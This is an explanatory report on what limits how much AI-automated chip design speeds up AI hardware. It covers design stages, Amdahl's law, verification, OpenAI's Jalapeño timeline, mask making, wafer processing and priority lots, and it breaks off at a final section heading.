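# What limits how much automated chip design speeds up AI hardware

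## The stages an AI chip passes through, and what speeding up one of them gains

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to run or train AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Engineers design these chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, and AI models now do a growing part of the work, from writing the code that describes a circuit to optimizing the circuit. The result is a design file. A factory then has to make the chip, engineers have to test whether it works, and someone has to build it into servers and install them in a data center before it adds to the world's AI computing power. How much automated design speeds up AI hardware therefore depends on how long these other steps take and whether better design changes them.

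### From plan to data center

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip's path into thirteen stages, beginning with planning. A company decides what the chip is for, when it must reach the market, and its targets for power, performance and area (PPA), the three measures engineers use to judge a circuit design. It also picks a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N3 or N2, and a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. Architects then split the chip into blocks and set the memory and bandwidth each one gets.

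Designers next write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuits do on each clock cycle. Wong and colleagues put the truly custom share at 20 to 30 percent in most large chips, with reused and licensed blocks making up the rest. While the RTL is still changing, engineers begin verification, the check before manufacture that a design does what its specification says, and they send parts of the code back for repair. Once the verification engineers have met their targets, the team freezes the RTL and then allows only bug fixes.

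Physical design turns the RTL into logic gates, places them on the die and routes the wires between them. The foundry supplies the rules in a process design kit (PDK), a package of files and models for one process node. The layout then goes through final checks on timing, power and manufacturability before tapeout, when the finished layout is handed to the foundry. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a June 2026 analyst note, 18 to 24 months from concept to tapeout is fast for a frontier accelerator, and the time for each of architecture, RTL, verification and physical design is measured in quarters.

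The foundry then makes the mask set, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the layout on silicon. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large inference chip, estimates that this takes two to three months at the leading edge. Wafer fabrication then takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association figures quoted by Wang (2026) in *Between Spark and Silicon*. Next, a packaging plant mounts the dies. AI accelerators use advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, which joins logic chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips, on one dense base. Final assembly and test can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, an electronic components trade association, though that figure is for chips in general.

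The first working samples to come back from the factory are called first silicon. Engineers power them on, test them and debug them, a stage called bring-up. If they find a fault they cannot work around, they order a respin, a revised version that needs new masks and another pass through the factory. Each version is called a stepping. Wong and colleagues say that the first, A0, rarely goes into production. A mask set at an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars. This is a non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), a one-time design cost that doesn't depend on how many chips the company sells.

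System integration, which puts the chips onto boards and into racks with their drivers and networking, can take a long time. Meta's engineers said at @Scale (2025) that the company's ZionEx racks went into production about 20 months after the Nvidia chip inside them became generally available, partly because of the pandemic. The last stage is the ramp, in which output and yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, rise from samples to full volume. SemiWiki, a trade site, estimates that a new chip of any kind takes two to three years to go from concept to first samples, and another 12 to 18 months to reach production.

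| Stage | Typical months | What overlaps with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | 3–9 | Early RTL |
| RTL | 6–12 | Verification |
| Verification | 6–12 | RTL, then physical design |
| Physical design, up to tapeout | 6–9 | Software on emulators |
| Masks | 2–3 | Software |
| Wafer fabrication | 3–5 | Software |
| Packaging and test | 1–2 | Software |
| Bring-up and qualification | 3–12, more with a respin | Software, system integration |
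| System integration | 3–12 | Bring-up |
| Ramp | 6–12 or more | The next generation's design |

Companies seldom publish stage-by-stage schedules, so the ranges before tapeout and after packaging are rough.

The development dates of OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, are unusually well documented. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it reported nine months from initial design to tapeout. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tapeout in November 2025. Both figures can be right because they start at different points. By late August 2026 the engineers had been working with physical chips for about three months, and a second stepping was in the factory. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) still listed production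 qualification as unfinished and gave the end of the year as the planned start of deployment. Shan and colleagues expected production to climb through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

OpenAI believes this is the fastest development cycle ever for a chip of this class, but the bulk of the chips still come about two years after tapeout. The nine months from design to tapeout are roughly a fifth of the three and a half years from first hire to volume production. According to a summary line in the June announcement, the chip went "from design to production in nine months", but "production" there can only mean tapeout.

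### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. The name comes from Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer, who argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless the step-by-step part of a program speeds up by nearly as much. He gave no equation. The modern form, which Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, set out, is

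S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the improvement touches, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. If the whole took time T, the untouched part still takes (1 − f)T and the improved part now takes fT/s. Dividing T by the sum of the two gives S.

Suppose a chip takes 40 months from plan to volume production and design takes 20 of them, so f, design's share of the time, is 0.5. If design becomes ten times faster, it takes 2 months and the whole project takes 22, so the overall speedup S is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Making design a hundred times faster would save only another 1.8 months. Even if design took no time at all, the project would still need the other 20 months, so S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 2.

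If a company cuts its chip design time by two thirds, s is 3. Design then takes about 7 months instead of 20, and the whole project takes about 27 months instead of 40, which makes it 1.5 times faster.

The overall speedup depends heavily on f, which is easy to overestimate. It is a share of elapsed time, not of labor. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70 percent of total project effort, but many engineers do that work in parallel, so a tool that saved all their hours would not shorten the schedule by 70 percent. "Design" may also mean much less than all the work before tapeout. In an example from Wang, generating code takes a fifth of the time needed to get a design change accepted, which Wang stresses is an assumption, not a measurement. Making code generation 20 times faster then makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, and even instant generation would make it only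 1.25 times faster.

Others expect a much larger speedup. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, thinks the timeline could credibly fall to one third of today's, which is an S of 3. Even instant design could achieve this on its own only if design now takes at least two thirds of the schedule. But Chen also expects cheaper and quicker hardware experiments, so the forecast is that several stages will speed up together.

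### Where chip projects depart from the formula

Amdahl's law is exact when stages run one after another and speeding up one doesn't change how long the others take. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2023) treats chip projects roughly this way, modeling time to market as the sum of design, tapeout, fabrication and packaging times. This is reasonable for the factory stages, because a wafer must be made before it can be packaged, but it works less well for everything outside the factory.

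Software teams, for example, start before the silicon arrives. They work on emulators, large machines that run the chip's RTL at a small fraction of its real speed, while other engineers are still laying out the chip. When tasks run side by side, the finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Suppose that after the RTL freeze the chip needs 14 months to get through physical design, masks, wafers and packaging, while the firmware needs 12, and that bring-up cannot start without both. Halving the firmware time would save nothing, and cutting six months from physical design would save only two, because bring-up would still have to wait for the firmware.

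Wang points out that a faster tool may also save no time if its output would have to wait in a queue for a mandatory review anyway. Similarly, a layout can be ready before the foundry has released the production version of its PDK, or before the date for which the company reserved wafers.

The stages after tapeout can also be sped up somewhat. Chip companies can get first silicon several weeks sooner by buying hot lots, which are wafers that the factory processes ahead of others. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (2025), Negele examined the steps from tapeout to mass production for a GPU and concluded that they could probably go faster still if design firms spent more on them than now makes economic sense.

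The other departure favors automated design, because good design work can shorten stages that no design tool touches, mainly by preventing a respin. Wang writes the expected delivery time as the time for a clean first pass plus, for each thing that might go wrong, its probability multiplied by the delay it would cause. If a respin would add eight months and has an even chance of happening, it adds four months to the expected delivery time. An extra month of verification that halved the risk would save two months on average, for a net gain of one month, although the team would look slower if only design time were measured. Conversely, a team that uses fast tools to tape out early with less checking can lose the time it saved once the chip is in the factory. Wang leaves open whether today's AI agents reduce the risk of a respin.

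There are also smaller effects of this kind. *ZettaLith* describes a layout so regular that calculating the masks would take much less computation. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's designers built in yield harvesting, which lets a company switch off defective parts of a chip and use the rest, so more of each wafer is usable while production ramps up.

### Four meanings of faster progress

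The discussion so far has been about the time from idea to deployment. Faster hardware progress can also mean less time between generations, more improvement per generation, or more chips made.

*Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025), from Synopsys, a major EDA vendor, reports that the time between AI chip generations has fallen from 18–24 months to 12. Individual projects take much longer, so companies overlap them. In August 2026, while the first Jalapeño was still in qualification, OpenAI had a second generation deep in development and a third taking shape. A company whose projects take 36 months can release a chip every year if it always has three under way. More design teams, or AI agents doing a team's work, can therefore shorten the interval between chips without shortening any project. However, each chip is still based on a three-year-old guess about what AI models will need.

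Improvement per generation is how much better each chip is than the last. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its GB200 systems, according to Shan and colleagues, though that figure covers the whole system, including a newer type of HBM. For Jalapeño, OpenAI credited AI assistance with cutting the area of one type of arithmetic unit by 8 percent and the area of the matrix engine by 10 percent. Area and performance per megawatt can't be compared directly, but the AI contribution to Jalapeño was clearly modest. A shorter interval between generations can also reduce the improvement in each one. A company that ships a chip 1.4 times better every year progresses no faster than one that ships a chip twice as good every two years.

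The number of chips the industry can make depends on whichever input is scarcest, whether that is wafers, packaging or memory. SEMI, an industry association, forecasts that capacity for advanced wafers will grow by 14 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. Faster design does not add to that capacity. If a new accelerator is ready six months early and the company's wafer allocation stays the same, the company makes new chips instead of old ones for those six months. If the new chip does twice the work per wafer, that half-year's production delivers twice the computing power it otherwise would have. After that, the company makes the same chips at the same rate as it would have on the later schedule, unless the next design is also early.

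## Design and verification before tapeout

Until tapeout, a chip exists only as files. Engineers write, test and lay out the design on computers, and if they make a mistake, they lose the time it takes to fix it. After tapeout, fixing the same mistake can require a new mask set and months in the factory. AI models can therefore help most before tapeout, but this is also when engineers have the strongest reason to check everything before they go on.

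### How the time and labor divide

Designers turn a chip's specification into RTL. Verification engineers use the same specification to write a reference model, which is a simpler program, and a testbench, which feeds inputs into the RTL and compares the results with the reference model's. The two groups work separately so that if a designer misreads the specification, the results will usually differ and a test will fail. A company that has one AI model write both the RTL and the reference model loses some of this protection, because the AI can misread the specification the same way both times.

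In one 2026 industry survey, verification took about half of project time. Wong and colleagues give a figure of up to 70 percent, but that is the top of a range and measures effort rather than time. Companies also classify work differently. When a test fails, a designer may spend two days tracing the fault, which one company will count as design and another as verification. On either estimate, writing RTL is the smaller part of the work. A tool that only writes code faster doesn't reduce the rest, and adds to it if the code has more bugs.

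Physical design is also iterative. After each round of placing and routing, a timing analysis lists the paths on which a signal arrives too late. In a chip that runs at 2 GHz, a signal has half a nanosecond to get from one register to the next. Engineers move or resize gates, or ask the designers to split a calculation across two clock cycles, and run the software again. If the RTL changes, engineers also have to repeat some of the verification.

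### Why verification takes so much

No one can test every case. An adder that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. An accelerator is even harder to test exhaustively because its behavior also depends on the data it has stored. Many of its bugs appear only when rare events coincide, such as a buffer filling up in the same cycle as a memory error arrives.

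Engineers therefore test a sample of cases. The testbench generates random inputs within legal limits, and the team tracks what the tests have reached. Code coverage is the share of the RTL's lines and branches that have run. Functional coverage is the share of situations on the team's own list that have occurred, such as the full buffer with the memory error. Bringing both up to target is called coverage closure. Random tests reach the common situations quickly, but the last few percent take much longer because an engineer has to work out what sequence of events would produce each missing situation, or show that nothing can.

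AI agents are well suited to much of verification. An agent can write a test aimed at one gap in the coverage, then run a simulation to see within minutes or hours whether the gap has closed. It is harder to know whether the list of situations to test is complete, since no coverage tool can flag a situation that nobody thought of. Even full coverage doesn't prove that a chip works, because a test can trigger a bug and still pass if nothing checks the corrupted result.

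Running the tests also takes machine time. A software simulator might run a whole large chip at roughly 100 clock cycles a second, and an emulator at about a million. At those speeds, simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation takes about 17 minutes on the emulator and nearly four months in the simulator. Teams therefore simulate single blocks and short stretches of activity, and keep the emulator for long jobs such as starting up the firmware or running part of an AI model. Performance models are faster because they leave out the circuit detail. OpenAI has one called chilisim that comes within 5 percent of measured hardware, according to Shan and colleagues, but such a model predicts speed and can't find logic bugs in the RTL.

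Formal verification uses proof instead of tests. An engineer states a property, for example that a full buffer never accepts new data, and a program either proves that the property holds in every state the circuit can reach or finds a sequence of inputs that breaks it. This is difficult because circuits can have so many states. A circuit with only 300 bits of memory can have up to 2^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Proof tools don't list the states one by one, but they still run out of time or memory on large designs, so engineers mostly use them on small, critical pieces. Engineers also use proof tools to confirm that the gates produced in physical design do the same thing as the RTL.

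### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the strongest test so far of what AI models can do for a frontier chip design, because it is a large accelerator on an advanced process node and its first samples worked well enough to run language models. When OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled the chip on June 24, 2026, OpenAI described the start of the nine months to tapeout only as "initial design".

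In August at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, OpenAI's engineers gave a more exact starting point, initial RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The tapeout came in November 2025, so the first RTL dates from about February 2025. According to Shan and colleagues, the tapeout covered the whole CoWoS design and not just the main die.

A good deal of work came before February 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design "inference AI" chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI had a team of about 20, had been planning a chip for around a year and had worked with Broadcom for months. The timeline shown at Hot Chips puts the architecture concept in late 2024. On February 10, 2025, Reuters reported that a team of 40 would finalize OpenAI's first chip design within a few months. The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise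 first custom chip design this year*, which carried the story, described a chip that, like Jalapeño, would use TSMC's 3-nanometer process and have HBM, extensive networking and a systolic array, which is a grid of arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbors.

It is odd that the chip's first RTL dates from about the time Reuters reported that the design would be finished within a few months. Reuters also called the chip training-focused, though it expected OpenAI to use it mainly for running models at first. Its sources may have been describing an earlier design that OpenAI reworked, or been too optimistic. Either way, OpenAI had probably made the main architectural choices before the nine months began.

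Jalapeño took nine months from first RTL to tapeout. The typical ranges given earlier add up to 12 to 21 months for that span if verification runs alongside the other work, so Jalapeño took 25 to 57 percent less time. Nine months would be ordinary if counted from the RTL freeze, because physical design alone usually takes six to nine months. From its architecture concept, Jalapeño took about 12 months, which is a third to a half less than the 18 to 24 months from concept that Futurum Group considers fast. Comparing the nine months with Futurum Group's range would overstate the saving at 50 to 62 percent, because the nine months exclude the architecture stage.

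Part of the speed came from Broadcom. OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. Broadcom also turned the design into something a foundry can make, a step called silicon implementation, and supplied the network switches. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says a custom chip typically takes one and a half to two years to design, and that Broadcom may also have shortened the schedule by reusing its own logic.

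The team also had experience designing chips. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, had helped run Google's custom chip program, and Thomas Norrie, another leader of the team, had built TPUs there. Reuters's count of 40 people covered OpenAI's staff but not Broadcom's engineers, so it is a poor measure of how much labor the chip took.

OpenAI says its models explored possible implementations, shortened the design, measurement and verification loops, and helped optimize the arithmetic circuits. In the Hot Chips talk, the engineers said they had used an internal model together with XLS, a language for describing hardware, and that major changes went in up to the day of the RTL freeze. Teams normally avoid big changes late in a project because each one forces them to repeat so much checking. If AI reduces that work, designers can wait longer before they settle what the chip should be,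 which is useful even when the tapeout date stays the same.

OpenAI has not said how long the project would have taken without the models, and its president, Greg Brockman, has given different impressions of how much time they saved. He told CNBC that how much the models had shortened the timeline "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. On OpenAI's podcast he spoke of saving weeks, and said he didn't think the models had found any optimizations that human designers couldn't have found, according to *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. If the models saved six weeks, the project would have taken about ten and a half months without AI, which would still have been very fast. But Brockman was talking about circuit optimizations in particular, and help with code and tests may have saved more time. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that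 AI speeds up chip design, though they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very good team. Nobody outside the project can yet tell how much each of these factors contributed.

The models used on Jalapeño were also from 2025, since they had to finish their part by that November. Current models could probably do more. OpenAI's second-generation chip will be a better test.

#### After the tapeout

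Accounts conflict on when the first silicon arrived. According to ServeTheHome's notes on the Hot Chips timeline, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was running in early 2026. Shan and colleagues count only three months of bring-up by late August, which would mean the chips arrived around May. May fits better with the usual time from tapeout to a finished chip, which Reuters had put at roughly six months. The earlier date may refer to tests on an emulator, or OpenAI may have paid for faster manufacture. By the June announcement, samples were running AI models in the lab at the clock speed and power planned for production.

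Design work continued after the tapeout. According to Shan and colleagues, the second stepping, B0, improves performance per watt by about 25 percent over the first, A0. The peak speed that OpenAI listed at Hot Chips is for B0, so OpenAI's specifications don't quite describe the working chip that the nine months produced.

OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). It planned to collect reliability data with its data center partners through January. By early December it was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of the chips into a data center that it will lease from SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. By then, 13 months after the tapeout, there was no public report that deployment had begun.

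### Redwood's two weeks

In August 2026, a company called Architect Labs reported a far shorter time: less than two weeks for the design and verification of its chip, Redwood. But no foundry has made Redwood. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can change by loading a new file.

FPGAs are a standard way to try out a design in working hardware, but the FPGA's maker has already done much of the work that a custom chip still needs. The transistors, wires, clock network and memory connections already exist and work, so the team doesn't have to lay out billions of transistors under a foundry's rules or get them to run at full speed within a power budget. An engineer who finds a bug in an FPGA design can also load a corrected version the same day, so a team can reasonably stop checking much earlier than it would before paying for masks.

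Redwood is therefore evidence about RTL and verification, and only for a design of its size. If its pace carried over to a frontier accelerator, RTL and verification would take half a month, but physical design would still take six to nine months. The time from first RTL to tapeout would fall from 12–21 months to about 6.5–9.5. That is about twice as fast, and not much better than Jalapeño, even though RTL and verification would be more than ten times faster.

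### What remains when labor is free

If AI agents did all the engineers' work before tapeout at no cost and without pausing, several things would still take time.

One limit is the running time of the design software. Suppose that placing, routing and analyzing a large block takes three days, and that the team needs 20 passes, each building on the last. Those passes take 60 days in total, however quickly an agent reads the results. An agent can still help by starting the next pass overnight, or by trying ten variants at once so that fewer passes are necessary. But running ten variants at once requires ten times as many computers and software licenses, which offsets some of the savings on labor.

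Emulators are expensive machines that projects within a company often share, and a team can't rent a thousand more for a week as it might with ordinary servers. Agents that propose more changes and write more tests need more emulator time, so once the emulators are busy around the clock, a faster agent only makes the queue longer.

Licensed circuit blocks can also delay a project. Jalapeño needs circuits that exchange data with HBM4 memory and drive 32 network lanes with a combined 800 gigabytes per second. These circuits are partly analog and their behavior depends on the process node, so a supplier usually makes a test chip before customers will trust the block. AI can help the supplier design the block, but the factory still has to make the test chip. A company can avoid this wait by choosing a block that already exists on its node, which may be much of the value a partner like Broadcom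 provides.

A foundry revises the process design kit (PDK) for a new node, the rules and models that chip designers work from, as it learns from real wafers. A team that works from an early version has to redo part of its layout when the rules change, so the foundry's pace limits any company that wants to be first on a new node. OpenAI could expect little of this rework on Jalapeño. According to Shan and colleagues, the chip's compute die uses TSMC's N3P and its input-output die uses N3E, and TSMC had both in production before OpenAI's engineers wrote their first RTL.

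Someone also has to decide what to build. Answering a prompt involves several kinds of work, some limited by arithmetic and some by memory bandwidth, and the mix changes as people use AI differently. OpenAI's engineers argued at Hot Chips that this makes a fleet of specialized chips inefficient, and they chose one balanced chip that can switch off the parts that a given phase of the work doesn't need. Simulations can compare the options for any given mix of work, but they can't predict what the mix will be in two years. OpenAI had an advantage here because it knows its own plans for future models. Industry sources told Reuters that a single version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million, so executives may also spend longer on the decision than an AI agent needs to write the RTL.

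### Checking a claimed reduction in design time

The length of the Jalapeño project depends heavily on which start and end points are used. The table gives approximate lengths in months. Dates from the first samples onward are estimates or plans.

| Counting from | To tapeout (November 2025) | To first samples (about May 2026) | To first deployment (planned for end of 2026) | To highest output (expected late 2027) |
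|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring, mid-2024 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 41 |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 37 |
| Initial RTL, about February 2025 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 34 |

The percentage saved also depends on the period measured. Suppose AI cuts the time between initial RTL and tapeout from 15 months to 9. The company could truthfully say that AI had cut design time by 40 percent. The same six months would shorten the whole period from first hiring to highest output by 13 percent, from 47 months to 41.

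To interpret a claim that AI cut chip design time by two thirds, a reader needs to know which start and end points the company used. "Design" may mean everything from concept to tapeout, only the RTL, or a single task such as writing tests for one block. "Finished" may mean that the RTL passed its tests, that the layout went to the foundry, or that a chip came back and worked. Unless the announcement gives a start and an end that engineers would recognize, such as first RTL and tapeout, the reader can't tell what share of the schedule the percentage applies to and so can't use it in Amdahl's law.

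The apparent speedup from AI also depends on which project is used for comparison. A revision of an existing chip reuses most of its RTL and tests, so it would be faster than the original even without AI. A small chip on an old node is easier than one like Jalapeño, whose die is as large as the factory's machines can print. The fairest comparison is with the same company's previous chip of similar size, made with the same outside partners on a node that was equally mature at the time. Few companies publish enough information to make that comparison.

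A team can always tape out sooner by accepting lower verification coverage. A reported design time is therefore easier to interpret when the company also says what the team had checked by the end of that time and how many steppings the chip needed before production.

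## Making masks, wafers and packages

After tapeout, the foundry and its partners need about 7 to 10 months at ordinary priority to turn the layout into packaged accelerators, if they do the steps one at a time.

| Step | Typical time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the patterns and making the masks | 2–3 months | Computation, then inspection and repair |
| Processing the wafers | 14–20 weeks | Mostly waiting between machines |
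| Testing the wafers and cutting them into dies | 1–4 weeks | Machine time and queues |
| Packaging with HBM, final assembly and test | About 8 weeks | Machine time and queues |

The mask and wafer estimates, given earlier, come from *ZettaLith* and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). The other two come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group built its 2026 dataset on AI chip components.

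### Masks

The foundry prints each layer by projecting light from a mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive film. The smallest features are near or below the wavelength of the light, so the light spreads. A mask drawn exactly like the design would print rounded corners and shortened lines. Software therefore distorts the shapes on the mask to cancel the effect, and adds tiny extra shapes that don't print but sharpen their neighbors. Engineers call this optical proximity correction.

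Computing the corrections for a typical mask set can take 30 million or more hours of CPU time, Nvidia reported in 2024. A foundry using 40,000 CPUs would need about a month. Nvidia sells software called cuLitho that does the work on GPUs, and in 2023 it said this would cut the time for a mask from two weeks to eight hours, according to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia works with TSMC, ASML and Synopsis on software*. Nvidia (2026) reports a much smaller gain at TSMC, of 20 to 50 percent in cost effectiveness or cycle time for the same cost of ownership. The 2023 figure was presumably for a large GPU cluster rather than for equal spending. Foundries can also use the extra computing power to make more accurate corrections, which improve the printed chip but don't deliver the masks any sooner.

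A mask shop then draws the corrected pattern with electron beams. The finest layers of a 3-nanometer chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and their masks are the hardest to make. *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* (Peters and Stolberg, 2023) reports that Samsung put the writing time for one EUV mask at 14 to 18 hours, and that NuFlare, which makes mask-writing machines, expected its next model to take 10 hours. The research firm SemiAnalysis says TSMC's original N3 process has about 25 EUV layers. At 16 hours per mask, one machine would take about 17 days to write the masks for those layers, but a mask shop can divide them among several machines.

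Inspection and repair are now the slowest part of making a mask, the lithographer Harry Levinson said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges* (2026). The mask shop has to find defects, confirm they are real, repair them and check the repairs. For an EUV mask, it must also first map the flaws in the blank so that it can place the pattern to avoid them. Masks for chips at 7 to 11 nanometers took an average of 11 days each, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019), and EUV masks take longer. Christopher Progler of Photronics, a mask maker, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* (2025) that many of his customers now worried more about delivery time than cost.

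A foundry can avoid some of the delay from making masks by starting wafers as soon as the first masks are ready, since the wafers won't need the last masks for months. But one late mask in the middle of the sequence can still delay every later step.

### Why wafer processing takes months

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each mask, machines typically lay down a material, coat the wafer with resist, expose the resist through the mask, etch away what the pattern leaves unprotected, strip the resist, and clean and inspect the result. The whole process can take up to 1,400 steps, according to SIA figures quoted by EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site.

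Chip factories measure their speed in days per mask layer because the work repeats for each layer. Robert Leachman, who studies chip factories at the University of California, Berkeley, put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best at 0.8 days in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017). EmbeddedRelated collected other estimates and chose 1 to 2 days.

TSMC doesn't publish the number of masks for its 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes. Virtue Market Research's *Mask Repair & Reticle Lifecycle Services Market Size (2026–2030)* gives a plausible range of 70 to 100 for advanced chips, though it is a weak source. Before EUV, foundries had to split the finest layers across two or three masks, and some chips needed more than 100 masks in total, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* (2026). EUV can print many of those layers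 with one mask each, so the count hasn't kept rising with each node.

Suppose a chip has 80 mask layers and the factory takes 1.5 days for each:

80 layers × 1.5 days per layer = 120 days, or about 17 weeks

This falls in the middle of the SIA's range of 14 to 20 weeks. It also matches the 120 days that Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, gives as typical for 2-nanometer chips, though the close agreement is partly luck. The same chip would take 23 weeks at 2 days per layer, which is longer than the SIA's range, and 9 weeks at Leachman's best pace.

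Exposure to light accounts for very little of this time. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* (2021) estimated that ten EUV machines could handle about 15,000 N3 wafers a month, at 30 to 35 exposures per wafer. That is about half an hour of EUV machine time per wafer. Other steps take longer, but wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting. They travel in lots of 25, so each wafer waits while a machine processes the other 24, and then the lot waits for the next machine.

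Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the average time a lot spends in the factory as the number of lots in process divided by the rate at which they start. If a factory has 12,000 lots in process and starts 4,000 a month, each lot takes three months on average. Having fewer lots in process could shorten that time, but then some machines would run out of work whenever an earlier machine broke down.

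The wait also depends on how busy the machines are. In the simplest textbook queue, with one machine and random arrival and processing times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average processing time, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50 percent the average wait equals one average processing time, at 80 percent it equals four, and at 95 percent it equals 19. Real factories have shorter waits because they use several machines for most steps and schedule the lots, but their waits also rise steeply as the machines approach full use. An EUV machine costs well over $100 million, so foundries keep their lines busy and accept longer waits.

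### Packaging and the lag to shipment

When a wafer is finished, the factory tests each die with fine probes, and a saw cuts the dies apart. A packaging plant mounts the good ones beside stacks of HBM on a CoWoS base, attaches the base to a larger board-like substrate, and tests the finished part. Packaging can't start until the memory arrives. If packaging fails, the company loses both the logic die and the memory, although Epoch AI puts the yield of mature CoWoS at 95 to 99 percent.

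Epoch AI assumes these lags between the use of each component and the sale of the accelerator:

| Component | Lag in weeks (range) | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | 10 (8–14) | Completion of the wafer |
| HBM | 8 (8–16) | Start of packaging |
| CoWoS packaging | 8 (6–10) | Start of packaging |

Epoch AI labels the first of these "logic die fabrication", but it starts when the foundry finishes the wafer, so it leaves out the months of wafer processing. Adding the SIA's 14 to 20 weeks to the central estimate of 10 weeks gives a lag of 24 to 30 weeks from wafer start. For the 80-layer chip, it would be 27 weeks.

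An accelerator that ships in mid-December therefore comes from a wafer the foundry started in early June. The customer had to commit to that wafer even earlier. TSMC now fixes its customers' capacity about six months before manufacturing starts, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (2026).

### What the published times count

Published figures for making a chip run from 8 weeks to 6 months, largely because they cover different steps.

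| Published time | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 weeks (Wong and colleagues) | Tapeout | First silicon |
| 3–4 months (Wong and colleagues) | Wafer start | Finished wafer |
| 4–6 months (Culpium) | Wafer start | Packaged chip |
| Up to 26 weeks (SIA) | Wafer start | Packaged and tested chip |
| About 6 months (Reuters) | Tapeout | Finished chip |

Different endpoints can't explain the difference between the first two rows, though, because the shorter time covers more of the work. The 8 to 12 weeks from tapeout must include making the masks as well as the wafers. Even if the masks took no time, an 80-layer chip would get only 0.7 to 1.05 days per layer. Eight to 12 weeks is realistic for an older process with 40 or 50 layers, or for a few samples that the foundry rushes. The 3 to 4 months fit ordinary wafers on an advanced node, and are the better starting point for a frontier accelerator.

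Reuters's figure of six months is also shorter than the 7 to 10 months that the steps add up to. Six months is possible, since Jalapeño probably took about that long from tapeout to first samples. A foundry can shorten the time to six months by starting wafers before the mask set is complete and by giving the samples priority.

### Priority lots

A priority lot, or hot lot, needs the same processing as any other lot. It saves time only by going to the front of the queue at each machine.

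In 2024 some Chinese customers were willing to pay TSMC 40 percent extra for its fastest service, the "super hot run", according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. Zuhair, in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay* (2026), cites a JPMorgan analyst who put the premium at up to 100 percent. Epoch AI's central estimate for a 3-nanometer wafer is $20,000, so a lot of 25 wafers costs about $500,000 and the premium adds $200,000 to $500,000. That is cheap for a company with hundreds of engineers waiting for first silicon. But TSMC doesn't guarantee that a customer will get the service, according to Culpium.

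Priority can't speed up volume production because it mostly moves the waiting to other lots. Suppose 100 lots would each spend 60 days in queues. If two of them skip every queue, the other 98 wait about 61 days, but if 50 skip, the other 50 wait 120 days. In practice, the favored lots would also start to queue behind one another. Foundries also sometimes hold a machine idle for an urgent lot, which lowers the whole line's output.

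DIGITIMES reported that in 2023 Nvidia placed large priority orders, called super hot runs, which brought TSMC's 5-nanometer lines almost to full use. Those lines had spare capacity before then. When a line is already full, a large priority order has to displace other customers' wafers.

### What better software could shorten

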